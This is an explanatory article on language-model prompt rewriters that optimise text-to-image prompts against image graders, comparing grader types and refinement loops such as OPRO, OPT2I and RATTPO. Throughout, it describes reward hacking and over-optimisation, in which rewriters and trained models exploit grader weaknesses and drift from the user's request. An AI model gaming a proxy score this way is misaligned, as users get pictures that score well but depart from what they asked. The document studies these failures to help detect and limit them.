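# Over-optimisation in prompt refinement: how language models drift toward wording that pleases an image grader

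## Prompts, image graders and over-optimisation

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Small changes in wording can alter the picture a good deal, so people tend to rewrite their prompts several times. In prompt refinement, a language model (the rewriter) takes over this work, repeatedly rewriting the user's text (the original prompt) to raise the score of the resulting pictures. The score comes from an image grader, a model that gives a picture a number, usually with a prompt as reference. Research papers call the grader a reward model or a verifier.

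Given the prompt "one person and three cats", the rewriter adds "cinematic portrait" and "8k resolution", and the score from a grader that counts objects rises from 0.75 to 1.00. The user didn't mention portraits, films or resolution. They may want some of the added words, but others may be in the prompt only because the score went up.

*T2I-CompBench++* (2023), a benchmark for pictures that combine several objects, checks numbers with an object detector, a program that finds and labels things in an image. If the prompt names n kinds of object, a picture earns 1/(2n) for each kind the detector finds and another 1/(2n) for each kind that appears in the right number. For a prompt with persons and cats, each of these items is worth a quarter. A single picture that scores 0.75 therefore contains both a person and cats but has one of the counts wrong, with two or four cats, for example. At 1.00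 both counts are right, which is a real gain for the user. But the rule awards no points for a cinematic look or fine detail. The score alone doesn't show whether the two phrases asking for these helped indirectly, perhaps by leading the image model to draw figures that are easier to detect, or had no effect and happened to be in a rewrite that succeeded for some other reason.

### From words and noise to a picture

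Image generation typically starts from random noise, which the model refines step by step into a picture that fits the prompt. A number called the seed determines the noise. The same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture, so measuring the effect of a change in wording requires keeping the seed fixed or averaging over many seeds.

*Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) added words to a base prompt, kept the seed fixed so that the noise stayed the same, and compared the new picture with the old one. Repeating "minimalist" removed details from the background, and by the fifth repetition it began to affect the subject as well. Often, though, repeating a word changed nothing, or changed something unrelated to the word's meaning.

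That unpredictability helps to explain the odd phrases that people add to image prompts. For *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, Oppenlaender (2022) spent the last three months of 2021 making pictures with an early system and following the Twitter community that shared such pictures. Its members routinely added phrases such as "trending on artstation" (ArtStation is a website where illustrators show their work), "highly detailed", "8k" or an artist's name. A word or phrase added for its effect on the look of the picture is called a style tag. Adding style tags makes sense because the models learned from pictures on the web and the text that accompanied them. A good prompt therefore resembles the text that would accompany the wanted picture if it were already online. The tags do not always work as their wording suggests. For example, users added the illustrator Greg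 Rutkowski's name more for the rich texture and detail it produced than to imitate him.

Oppenlaender also recorded a cost. Extra verbiage may improve detail and general quality, but "at the expense of the subject becoming less controllable".

Automatic rewriters learned from people to add style modifiers to prompts. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected 90,000 human-written prompts and found that most consisted of the main content and a string of modifiers. They used these prompts to train a rewriter, Promptist. Given "The roof is wet from the rain", Promptist kept the sentence unchanged and added, among other things, "digital painting, artstation, concept art, smooth, sharp focus". The new prompt specifies a painting, which the user neither requested nor ruled out.

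### The task as a formula

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Agnostic Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, state the aim of prompt refinement as an optimisation problem. With the noise written out, it reads:

p̂ = arg max E[ R( G(p, z), p₀ ) ], over all p in M(p₀)

- p₀ is the original prompt, p is any candidate rewrite, and p̂ is the rewrite that wins.
- M(p₀) is the set of prompts that keep the meaning of p₀.
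- G is the text-to-image model and z the random noise, so G(p, z) is the picture that the model makes from wording p and noise z.
- R is the image grader. R(G(p, z), p₀) is its score for that picture, with the original prompt as the reference.
- E is the average over all possible noise, and "arg max" means: take the p for which this average is highest.

It is impossible to average a prompt's score over all possible noise, so researchers use a few random draws. Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, generated four images for each prompt. Kim and colleagues used ten in the November 2026 version of their work, then measured the winning prompt on ten new draws. Because the highest of many noisy averages is partly due to luck, the score from the original draws would overstate how good the prompt is.

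Two parts of the formula protect the user: the restriction to M(p₀), and the use of p₀ instead of p as the grader's reference.

Suppose the counting grader compared each picture with the rewrite that produced it instead of with the original prompt, p₀. The rewriter could shorten "one person and three cats" to "one cat", the image model could easily draw one cat, and the picture would get a perfect score. Measured against p₀, the same picture scores only 0.25, all of it for containing a cat, because the number of cats is wrong and the person is missing. Mañas and colleagues and Hao and colleagues both insist on scoring against the user's own text for this or a similar reason.

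Fixing the reference at p₀ protects only what the grader checks. It keeps the cats in the picture because the grader counts cats, but it does not prevent an unrequested mood. Some graders do not take a prompt as input. The aesthetic predictor that Hao and colleagues used scores only how pleasing a picture is, so if it is the only grader, R does not depend on p₀. They paired it with a relevance score that compares the picture with the original prompt.

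The restriction to M(p₀) must therefore preserve anything the grader doesn't measure. Formally, a prompt outside M(p₀) cannot be selected, however high its score, but in working systems the restriction is usually a sentence in the rewriter's instructions. Kim and colleagues implement it by instructing the language model to write paraphrases that keep the semantic meaning. Mañas and colleagues define the allowed set as all the paraphrases that a language model can produce from the prompt, which comes close to allowing whatever the rewriter returns. Neither search includes a step that rejects rewrites for breaking the instruction, so a rewrite that changes the meaning is still selected if it scores best against p₀.

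Even a strict check would need a definition of meaning, and reasonable people will disagree about one. For example, a "cinematic portrait" of one person and three cats has the same contents as "one person and three cats", but a user who wanted a snapshot for a child's birthday card would probably say the two prompts mean different things.

### Searching at the time of use, or training in advance

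There are two ways to look for p̂. One is to search at the time of use, as Mañas and colleagues and Kim and colleagues do. The rewriter proposes a few versions of the user's prompt, the image model draws them, the grader scores the pictures, and the rewriter uses the results to try again. The history is the list of prompts already tried in a run, with their scores. Kim and colleagues also supply hints, short pieces of advice on how to raise the score, which a language model writes from the history. The budget is the number of rewritten prompts scored in one run. Kim and colleagues use a budget of 160 in their main experiments (20 rounds of eight prompts), and Mañas and colleagues use at most 150 (30 rounds of five).

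The alternative is to train the rewriter beforehand. Hao and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, until it tended to produce high-scoring rewrites of any prompt. Kim and colleagues estimate that this training takes 80 days on one graphics processor. Afterwards, the rewriter can rewrite a new prompt without using the grader.

The choice between a search and a trained rewriter affects where over-optimisation appears. A search can find a weakness in the grader that matters for only one prompt, and its history records how the wording changed. A trained rewriter applies what it has learned to every prompt. Hao and colleagues show Promptist's rewrites of prompts for a rabbit in a space suit, a set of railway tracks, a wet roof and some dancing cats, and all four contain the word "artstation".

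### Proxy, over-optimisation and drift

The user wants a satisfying picture, but no program can measure that directly. The grader's score is therefore used as a proxy, which is a score that someone optimises in place of the thing they care about.

Over-optimisation means raising a proxy score past the point where further gains improve what it stands for, and sometimes to the point where they harm it. The term comes from work on text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one large grader in place of human judges, trained smaller graders to imitate it, and optimised a language model's answers against the smaller graders. As optimisation went on, the smaller graders' scores kept rising, but the large grader's score rose and then fell. Some papers use the term only for the fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri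 and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. The wider sense is more useful to someone running a refinement loop, because continuing through a plateau already wastes compute and may keep adding tags to the prompt.

Gao and colleagues link the effect to Goodhart's law, which they quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is more a warning than a theory, and it does not indicate how soon a measure stops being good.

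Reward hacking is the wider term for exploiting a faulty score. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a model learning to use weaknesses in the reward to score well while doing badly at the true goal. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) gives an easily applied version for images, in which the scores rise but people judge the images to be worse. Many papers use "reward hacking" and "over-optimisation" interchangeably, though the terms differ in emphasis. A model can exploit a flaw in the grader from the first step, whereas over-optimisation implies that the grader's score was a fair guide for a while.

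Detecting either one requires a held-out grader, which plays no part in the search and only checks its result. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports the typical pattern from training an image model. The proxy and held-out scores rose together at first, but later the held-out score stalled or declined while the proxy levelled off or fluctuated. The trained model also began adding people to scenes when the prompt hadn't mentioned any, apparently because the grader gave higher scores to pictures with people in them. The experiment changed the image model itself, whereas prompt refinement changes only the words, so the result shows what to look for in prompt refinement but not how often it happens there.

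Rewriting a prompt risks drift, where the new prompt moves away from what the user requested. Drift by contradiction removes or changes something the user asked for, as when three cats become two. Drift by addition puts in something the user did not ask for, such as the cinematic portrait. Contradiction is nearly always a fault, but addition is harder to judge, because a short prompt leaves many details for the image model to fill in and some users will welcome the help.

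Checks on rewritten prompts can miss additions entirely. Kim and colleagues had a language model compare original and rewritten prompts, and it found no drift in the output of their own method. But the model was instructed to count only what the rewrite had removed or contradicted, and not compatible new details of style or scenery. One of the rewrites they show turned a plain sentence about a car on a road into a description of a classic cream-coloured car in the Mediterranean countryside, with olive trees, lavender fields and distant villages. Nothing in it contradicts the original sentence, so these additions would not count as drift even if the user had pictured a wet motorway.

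## Choosing an image grader and knowing what it rewards

Prompt refinement raises whatever the grader measures, so the choice of grader largely determines which wording the search keeps. The five kinds of grader in common use work from different information, so wording that raises one score can lower another.

### Aesthetic predictors

An aesthetic predictor estimates how highly people would rate the look of a picture. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses one built on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers (vectors). The predictor multiplies each number in the picture's vector by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score on a scale from 0 to 10. The weights come from fitting this sum to human ratings of pictures.

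The predictor's score is calculated without the prompt, so it does not penalise a picture for leaving out the subject. Ma and colleagues note that the predictor often favours highly stylised pictures that depart from their prompts. Style tags easily produce such pictures, so a search against this predictor alone is likely to add them to the prompt. Promptist learned to add "artstation" even though its training score also rewarded relevance.

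### CLIP similarity

CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with texts, so that a picture's vector points in roughly the same direction as the vector of a fitting caption. CLIPScore uses this directly as a grade:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max( cos(v, t), 0 )

- v is the vector of the picture.
- t is the vector of the prompt, with the words "A photo depicts" in front.
- cos(v, t) is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

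In practice the scores stay in a narrow band. Pictures that Ma and colleagues made with FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open image model, averaged 0.71, or a cosine of only 0.28. Keeping the best of about 96 pictures for each prompt raised the average to 0.82, or a cosine of 0.33.

CLIP similarity compares one vector for the whole picture with one for the whole sentence, so it captures the general subject better than details such as the number of cats. It is also a weak measure of visual quality, and it can fail outright under strong optimisation. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, retrained an image model to raise its CLIP similarity. The model's mean score on GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colours and positions, fell from 0.69 to 0.13.

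Prompt refinement leaves the image model unchanged, so damage on that scale is unlikely. Refinement is more likely to produce very literal wording, with the original prompt's nouns repeated or moved to the front and anything the user didn't name removed from the background.

### Models of human preference

ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) predict which of two pictures people would choose. Their developers took CLIP or a similar network, BLIP, and continued its training on records of people's choices. HPSv3, a later member of the HPS series, starts instead from a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts pictures. A common way to link scores to choices is:

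P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^( s(B) − s(A) ))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two pictures. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. If the scores are equal, each picture has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one picture leads by one point, its chance is 73%.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the absolute level has no meaning by itself, and developers use different scales. In Ba and colleagues' tests, pictures from FLUX.1-dev averaged 22.0 on PickScore, 0.98 on ImageReward and 0.28 on HPS. A rise of 0.1 that means very little on PickScore would be very large on HPS.

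These graders take the prompt as input, so an image that lacks a requested subject can score lower. But a click records which picture someone chose and not why, so the score mixes fidelity to the prompt with everything else that sways people. The mixture depends partly on the instructions given to raters, which Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) compared in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. PickScore's data came from people who clicked on the image they personally preferred. HPS raters weighed aesthetic appeal, image quality and the match to the text. The instructions for ImageReward's raters covered the match to the text, fidelity and harmlessness, but did not mention personal taste.

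The choice of raters matters too. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *Position*, a paper on aesthetic bias, that 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40. Raters had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists before they could take part, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. These rules make the data cleaner but discard the pictures on which tastes differ.

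#### Requests for unattractive pictures

Guo and colleagues tested image graders on prompts that deliberately ask for pictures most people would mark down. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add two to four unpopular traits to each, such as poor lighting or blur. Image models generated a picture from each version, and each grader scored both pictures against the altered caption. A large vision-language model judged which picture fitted that caption better, and its ratings agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

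CLIP gave the higher score to the picture that fit the prompt in 91% of pairs, and BLIP did so in 97%. HPSv3 did so in only 38%, which is worse than chance. Most of the other preference models also did worse than the models they were trained from, so the cause is probably the preference training and not the difficulty of the prompts. One weakness of the test is that a grader could do well simply by favouring unattractive pictures, because the published accuracy and F1 figures imply that the unattractive picture was the right answer in nearly every pair.

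A second test used 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects. For each one, an image model generated a clean picture of the same content. HPSv3 scored both against a caption that specified the effect, and still rated the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

The result was similar for emotions. When the prompt described an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version of a face above the happy one in only 19% of cases, compared with 96% for BLIP. If a user asks for a gloomy kitchen or a bad phone snapshot, a loop built on HPSv3 is therefore likely to favour brighter and sharper wording, even though it still scores images against the original prompt.

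#### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues traced one such bias from raters to graders. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which were of similar quality, people tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive. Asking about image quality instead of aesthetic preference weakened the effect but did not remove it.

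The researchers then took 100 photographs of faces and edited 40 traits one at a time, at four strengths each, producing 16,000 pictures. They scored each picture with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other trait for PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. For MPS, another preference model built on CLIP, attractiveness and a pointed nose tied for the strongest correlation. CLIP itself and the aesthetic predictor showed no such pattern. For ImageReward the correlation was weaker, and it disappeared when a language model wrote a separate caption for each picture.

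Editing a face may also change the quality of the picture, so the researchers checked HPSv3 on two collections of real photographs. The correlation persisted but was lower, at 0.35 in both.

In the last experiment, the researchers used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise in 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The predicted attractiveness of the faces from one image model, PixArt-α, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pictures moved toward the opposite of the request even though HPSv2.1 scored them against the user's own words at every step.

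#### Unrequested people and animation

The unrequested people in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* also came from training against a preference model, which had learned from about 800,000 human comparisons. The same training run also shifted pictures toward anime or illustration when the prompt did not specify a realistic look. Both effects appeared late in training, and the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often either effect occurred. The paper also reports that the grader tended to score appealing pictures with small mismatches higher than plainer ones that followed the prompt exactly.

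In prompt refinement, the equivalent would be a rewrite that adds "a young woman" or "anime style" to a request that mentions neither.

#### How the preference models compare

The agreement figures in the table come from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* and are averages over four collections of human choices, where guessing would give 50%. For the second version of HPS, the agreement figure is for HPSv2 and the other two figures are for its update, HPSv2.1.

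| Grader | Built on | Agreement with human choices | Fitting picture scored higher, unattractive requests | Correlation with attractiveness of a face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65% | 76% | 0.30 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 69% | 85% | 0.64 |
| HPSv2 / HPSv2.1 | CLIP | 70% | 57% | 0.68 |
| MPS | CLIP | 71% | 71% | 0.49 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 75% | 38% | 0.52 |

HPSv3 is the best of the five at predicting what people choose and the worst at favouring images that follow an unusual request. Both can be true because a model of average preference is most accurate when it follows the majority. The top grader on a preference benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for a user with an unusual request.

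### Yes/no questions about the picture

A question-answering grader checks the image against the prompt item by item. The best-known method is the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), which Cho and colleagues published in 2023. A language model splits the prompt into its smallest claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question. A second model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of yes answers. Some questions depend on others, so if there is no cat, a question about the cat's colour counts as a no.

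For "one person and three cats", the questions might be:

1. Is there a person?
2. Is there exactly one person?
3. Are there cats?
4. Are there exactly three cats?

A picture with one person and two cats scores 3/4. If the person is missing, the second question fails along with the first, so the score is at most 2/4.

DSG's advantage over CLIP is that each error visibly lowers the score, and the list of answers shows which item failed. This makes DSG a natural target for refinement aimed at consistency with the prompt, and Mañas and colleagues use it this way. Ma and colleagues give some idea of how other graders relate to such checks. For each prompt, they kept the highest-scoring of many pictures, then applied question-answering tests from T2I-CompBench, the forerunner of T2I-CompBench++. Selection by ImageReward raised the texture score from 0.63 to 0.74, while selection by the aesthetic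 predictor lowered it to 0.58.

No question covers additions, so an image of one person and three cats gets full marks whether the setting is a plain room or a ruined cathedral. Once every answer is yes, further search cannot raise the score, and the choice among rewrites with full marks is arbitrary. If the answering model misses a cat half hidden behind a chair, the search will favour wording such as "three separate cats, all fully visible, side by side", which helps the count but may spoil the natural scene the user had in mind.

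### A multimodal model with a rubric

Instead of training a special grader, one can give a general vision-language model a picture, a prompt and written criteria. The LLM Grader of Ma and colleagues asks Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, for five sub-scores:

- **Accuracy to prompt:** whether everything requested is present and correct.
- **Originality:** how imaginative the picture is.
- **Visual quality:** detail, lighting and realism.
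- **Internal consistency:** whether the parts of the picture fit together.
- **Emotional resonance:** how well the picture conveys the intended mood.

The final score is the average of the five criteria. Only one of them is mainly about following the prompt, so gains of 5 points each on originality and resonance cancel out a loss of 10 points on accuracy. For originality, the grader is even told to look for evidence of "creativity beyond a literal interpretation", which is close to telling it to reward drift by addition.

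The published sub-scores show where there is room to gain. FLUX.1-dev began at 93 for visual quality and 97 for consistency, and neither score moved much when the researchers kept the prompts unchanged and used three other graders combined to pick the best of 64 pictures for each. Originality rose from 68 to 75, resonance from 74 to 79 and accuracy from 89 to 94. Originality and resonance together account for almost three quarters of the total gain. A rewriter that can add a storm or a sad expression to the prompt has a more direct way to raise both.

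A rubric is easy to change, however, while every other kind of grader needs new training to change what it rewards. Someone who wants images that strictly follow the request can drop the originality criterion, give accuracy more weight or add a criterion that deducts points for unrequested content.

*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) is a large comparison of such a judge's ratings with people's. Three people rated each picture on four criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same pictures. The table compares the rank correlation between the model and people with the rank correlation between each person and the other two.

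| Criterion | Model and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Coherence of the content | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Freedom from visual flaws | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The model matched or beat a single human rater on everything except visual flaws, where it was too lenient and gave too little weight to faults that people consistently noticed, such as unreadable text.

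These averages cover pictures of very different quality from 14 image models. For pictures that GPT-Image-1, the strongest of these models, made from text alone, the correlation between the judge and people fell to 0.39. People also agreed less with each other about these pictures, probably because nearly all of them were good and differed little in quality. A refinement loop also compares pictures from a single image model, made from variants of one prompt, so the judge's reliability there is likely to be nearer 0.39 than the averages.

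### Choosing among pictures while the prompt stays fixed

Drift in a refinement loop could come from the rewriter, which may habitually add adjectives, or from the grader, whose scores determine what the loop keeps. Ma and colleagues' search had no rewriter, so it isolates the grader's effect. They kept each prompt fixed, generated many images from different random noise, and chose the one with the highest score. The image model didn't change either, so any loss on other measures must come from selecting images by the grader's score.

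They ran this search on 200 prompts. The table gives the average scores of the selected pictures.

| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | LLM Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

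Selecting for either looks or match to the text lowered the score for the other. The researchers call this "verifier hacking", a rather strong name for losses of 2 to 3%, especially as the LLM Grader's score went up in every row. Selecting by ImageReward lowered none of the other scores. Averaging the ranks from three graders gave the best LLM Grader result, which supports combining graders.

The losses were probably small because every candidate was a picture that the image model would produce from that prompt. Stronger optimisation can do more harm even when the prompt stays fixed. In the experiment with unattractive faces, the search adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score, instead of picking from random draws, and produced the opposite of what was requested. A prompt rewriter can also reach pictures that the original prompt would hardly ever produce. The 2 to 3% losses are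 therefore a poor guide to how much harm a prompt search could do.

### When added detail lowers the score

Ba and colleagues found that many graders give lower scores to elaborate pictures, so a search that uses one of them may not favour longer prompts. They had language models refine 800 basic prompts, then made pictures from both versions with six image models. With all six, pictures from the refined prompts scored lower on CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPS and PickScore, and higher only on the aesthetic predictor.

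ImageReward fell from 0.19 to −0.08 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, but only from 0.98 to 0.97 with FLUX.1-dev. The changes in HPS were tiny throughout.

The explanation that Ba and colleagues offer starts from the amount of information in a picture. Part of it, I(v;t), is information that the picture v shares with the text t. The rest, I(v|t), is extra, such as texture, atmosphere and background. They approximate CLIP similarity as:

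CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) × ( I(v;t) + I(v|t) ) )

Suppose the text contains 4 units of information, I(t), and the picture shows all of them along with 5 units of extra detail. The result is 4 / √(4 × 9), or 0.67. With 12 units of extra detail, it falls to 4 / √(4 × 16), or 0.50, although the picture still shows everything in the text. CLIP does not compute these quantities, so the formula is more an analogy than a derivation, but it fits the direction of the results.

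Ba and colleagues regard the lower scores as a defect because they consider the refined pictures better. They assumed this rather than basing it on a human vote between the basic and refined pictures. One of their example refined prompts ends with cinematic post-processing and 8K resolution. If a user wanted exactly what the basic prompt described, a lower score for the elaborated version is correct.

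Their remedy brings the opposite risk. They trained new graders on comparisons that always label the picture from the refined prompt as the best. One of these graders, which scores the picture alone, gave higher scores to the refined pictures with all six image models. Such a grader may suit a user who welcomes embellishment, but in a refinement loop it would remove one of the few checks on additions.

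Despite this finding, a loop that uses CLIP or ImageReward could drift toward style tags. The language models in this study refined the prompts without seeing any scores, so the results describe the average effect of elaboration. A search keeps the exceptions, the rewrites whose additions happened to raise the score.

### Matching the grader to the purpose

The grader also affects the advice in the loop, because a language model that writes hints from the history will recommend whatever raised that grader's score. The table lists the failures to look for first in a long run. Some follow directly from the studies above, and others are inferences from how the score works.

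| Purpose of the run | Suitable grader | Predictable failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every requested object, number and colour is present | Yes/no questions (DSG) or an object counter | Unrequested style and scenery at no cost; stiff, list-like scenes |
| The general subject is right and the picture stays plain | CLIP similarity | Literal, sparse pictures; errors in number and detail |
| The picture looks impressive and another check covers the content | Aesthetic predictor | Piles of style tags; a painted look; a changed or missing subject |
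| The picture appeals to a broad audience | PickScore or HPSv3 | Polished, cheerful pictures; better-looking people than requested |
| The picture shows ordinary people | ImageReward | A weaker pull toward attractive faces, but lower agreement with human choices overall |
| The picture is deliberately dark, rough or sad | CLIP or BLIP matching | Little control over quality; intended and accidental flaws look alike to the grader |
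| Several qualities matter at once | Vision-language model with a rubric written for the task | Gains in mood and originality that hide a loss of accuracy; overlooked flaws such as garbled text |

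## Running the refinement loop with scores and hints

The pseudocode below describes the refinement loop in RATTPO (Reward-Agnostic Test-Time Prompt Optimization), a method by Kim and colleagues. Without the hints, the loop is similar to earlier ones.

```
history = empty list
hint    = none

repeat for each round:
    examples = best prompts in history, with their scores
    rewrites = rewriter(original_prompt, examples, hint)

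    for each prompt in rewrites:
        pictures = image_model(prompt), once per noise sample
        score    = average of grader(picture, original_prompt)
        add (prompt, score) to history

    hint = hint_writer(selected prompts and scores from history)

return the highest-scoring prompt in history
```

In the first round the history is empty, so the rewriter only paraphrases the original prompt. From the second round on, it also receives the best prompts so far, their scores and the current hint. Neither language model receives the pictures, so the scores are their only source of information about the grader.

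RATTPO's history starts empty and only rewrites enter it, so it always returns a rewrite, even if the user's own wording would have scored higher. Mañas and colleagues put the original prompt and its score into the history first, so their loop can return it unchanged. Their approach is worth copying in any such loop.

### OPRO: learning from scored examples

The loop comes from work on text. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it to find short instructions that improve a language model's answers, for example to school maths questions. Their method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), gives the rewriter the 20 best instructions so far, their accuracies and a few sample questions, then prompts it for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. Each round adds eight instructions, and a full run has 200 rounds.

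One run started from "Let's solve the problem", which gave an accuracy of 60.5%. By round 6 the rewriter had produced "Let's do the math!", which gave 78.2%. After another 101 rounds, accuracy reached 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

Yang and colleagues noticed that the average score of the eight new instructions often jumped, several rounds after a single very good one appeared. In those rounds, the rewriter produced instructions similar to the good one. These pushed weaker ones out of the history, so the rewriter had more and more examples in the same style to imitate. Imitation speeds up the search, but the rewriter also copies features that the top prompts share but that didn't contribute to their scores, which can include style tags in image prompts.

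The order of the examples and the temperature, which controls how varied a language model's output is, both affect how strongly the rewriter imitates. Listing the examples from worst to best worked better than the reverse order or a random one, possibly because language models tend to repeat what comes last in their input. At low temperatures the rewriter often repeated one instruction for tens of rounds, and at high temperatures it often ignored the history.

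The effect of a phrase also depends on the words around it. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% on the maths test and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. Combining them as "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%. Recommending a phrase because it appeared in a good prompt, as hints usually do, is therefore unreliable.

### OPT2I: the same loop for pictures

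Mañas and colleagues adapted the method to images and called it OPT2I. It shows the rewriter the five best prompts and asks for five paraphrases that keep the meaning of the original. In early tests they found a single score too coarse to guide the rewriter, so they made the feedback more detailed. With DSG, the grader that asks yes/no questions, the rewriter receives the result for each question.

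Work on text supports this choice. In *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), a study of language models as optimisers, Lumer and colleagues found that feedback on separate dimensions transfers better than a single score when the judge is noisy.

The rewriter often emphasised neglected items by moving them to the start of the prompt or describing them more fully. For example, it changed "a flower" to "a vibrant flower arrangement", a small drift through added detail. The rewriter was told to favour substitutions and reorderings over additions, but the prompts still grew longer and less similar to the original, levelling off only near the 30th and last round. All the instruction variants that Mañas and colleagues compared included this instruction, so its effect is unknown.

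OPT2I stops when a prompt reaches a perfect score. With DSG, runs averaged 7 rounds for everyday captions and 20 for a set of difficult prompts. Stopping early saves computing time and prevents further additions once every answer is yes, but it also makes the result depend on the questions being answered correctly. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", every optimised prompt the researchers show scored 100% even though the number of teacups was still wrong.

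Their other grader, a version of CLIPScore that scores each noun phrase separately, rarely gives such a clear signal to stop. In one example, about a toilet, the pictures followed the prompt better for a while and then degenerated as the rewrites overemphasised certain elements, but the score kept rising throughout.

Much of OPT2I's gain comes from trying many wordings. On the difficult prompts, with Llama-2 as the rewriter, the best of 150 paraphrases written without feedback raised the DSG score by 19.2 points, compared with 22.2 for the full loop. On everyday captions, the gains were 10.7 points without feedback and 11.2 with the full loop.

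A more recent loop also suggests that long runs add little. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), a vision-language model either passes each picture or returns written criticism of its structure, appearance and fit to the prompt. The criticism mainly helped to repair objects, relations and layout. Once the main errors were fixed, further rounds soon stopped improving the pictures.

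### RATTPO in 2025: one hint from twenty prompts

OPT2I's instructions explain to the rewriter what the grader measures, so a new grader needs new instructions. Kim and colleagues wanted one set of instructions for every grader, so they removed the explanation and had a second language model work out from the history what raises the score.

The 2025 version instructs the rewriter to produce eight rewrites that "improve the visual quality of the resulting images", each preserving the original prompt's meaning in under 70 words. The wording about visual quality is the same even when the grader only counts objects. The word limit does little to restrain additions to a short request, since a two-word prompt can grow to almost 70 words.

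The hint writer receives 20 prompts drawn at random from the history, along with their scores. Its instructions are to guess how to raise the score and explain how in a single line. The instructions do not include the original prompt, so the hint writer cannot check its advice against the user's words. Only the rewriter, which receives both the hint and the user's text, is responsible for keeping the meaning.

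The table compares the settings. The last column is for the version of November 2026.

| | OPRO | OPT2I | RATTPO, 2025 | RATTPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rounds × new prompts per round | 200 × 8 | 30 × 5 | 20 × 8 | 20 × 8 |
| Pictures per prompt | none (text task) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Guidance besides overall scores | sample questions | result for each question or noun phrase | one hint | four competing hypotheses |
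| Basis for the hints | no hints | no hints | 20 random prompts | 16 best and 16 worst prompts |

A full run of the 2025 version generates 480 pictures and takes about ten minutes on one A6000 graphics card. The 2026 settings require 1,600 pictures.

### How much the hints contribute

Kim and colleagues ran the 2025 version with and without hints against the Promptist reward, which combines an aesthetic predictor with CLIP similarity, and against an object detector that checks whether objects are in the right positions. Each search had a budget of 160 prompts, and each figure is an average over three runs.

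| What the rewriter received | Promptist reward | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | −0.325 | 0.133 |
| The original prompt only | 0.372 | 0.316 |
| Also the best prompts with scores | 0.565 | 0.395 |
| Also extra random prompts with scores | 0.522 | 0.387 |
| The best prompts and hints | 0.683 | 0.416 |

As with OPT2I, most of the gain came from paraphrasing the prompt and keeping the best version. On the Promptist reward, paraphrasing accounted for about 69% of the improvement, the scored examples for 19% and the hints for 12%. Replacing the hint with extra examples did not help, so the hint's benefit does not come just from giving the rewriter more of the history.

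The evidence that hints help is stronger for the Promptist reward than for the position score. The Promptist reward rose by 0.118 with hints, which is fairly large compared with the standard deviation across runs (0.090 with hints and 0.033 without). The position score rose by 0.021 with hints, which is smaller than its standard deviation of 0.038 without hints and could easily be chance.

The researchers swapped hints between graders to test whether hints carry information about a particular grader. They first optimised for the Promptist reward but gave the rewriter hints produced for the same user prompts under ImageReward, a model of human preference. The score was 0.579, barely above the 0.565 without hints. When they optimised for ImageReward using hints produced under the Promptist reward, the score was 1.065, compared with 1.081 without hints and 1.132 with ImageReward's own hints.

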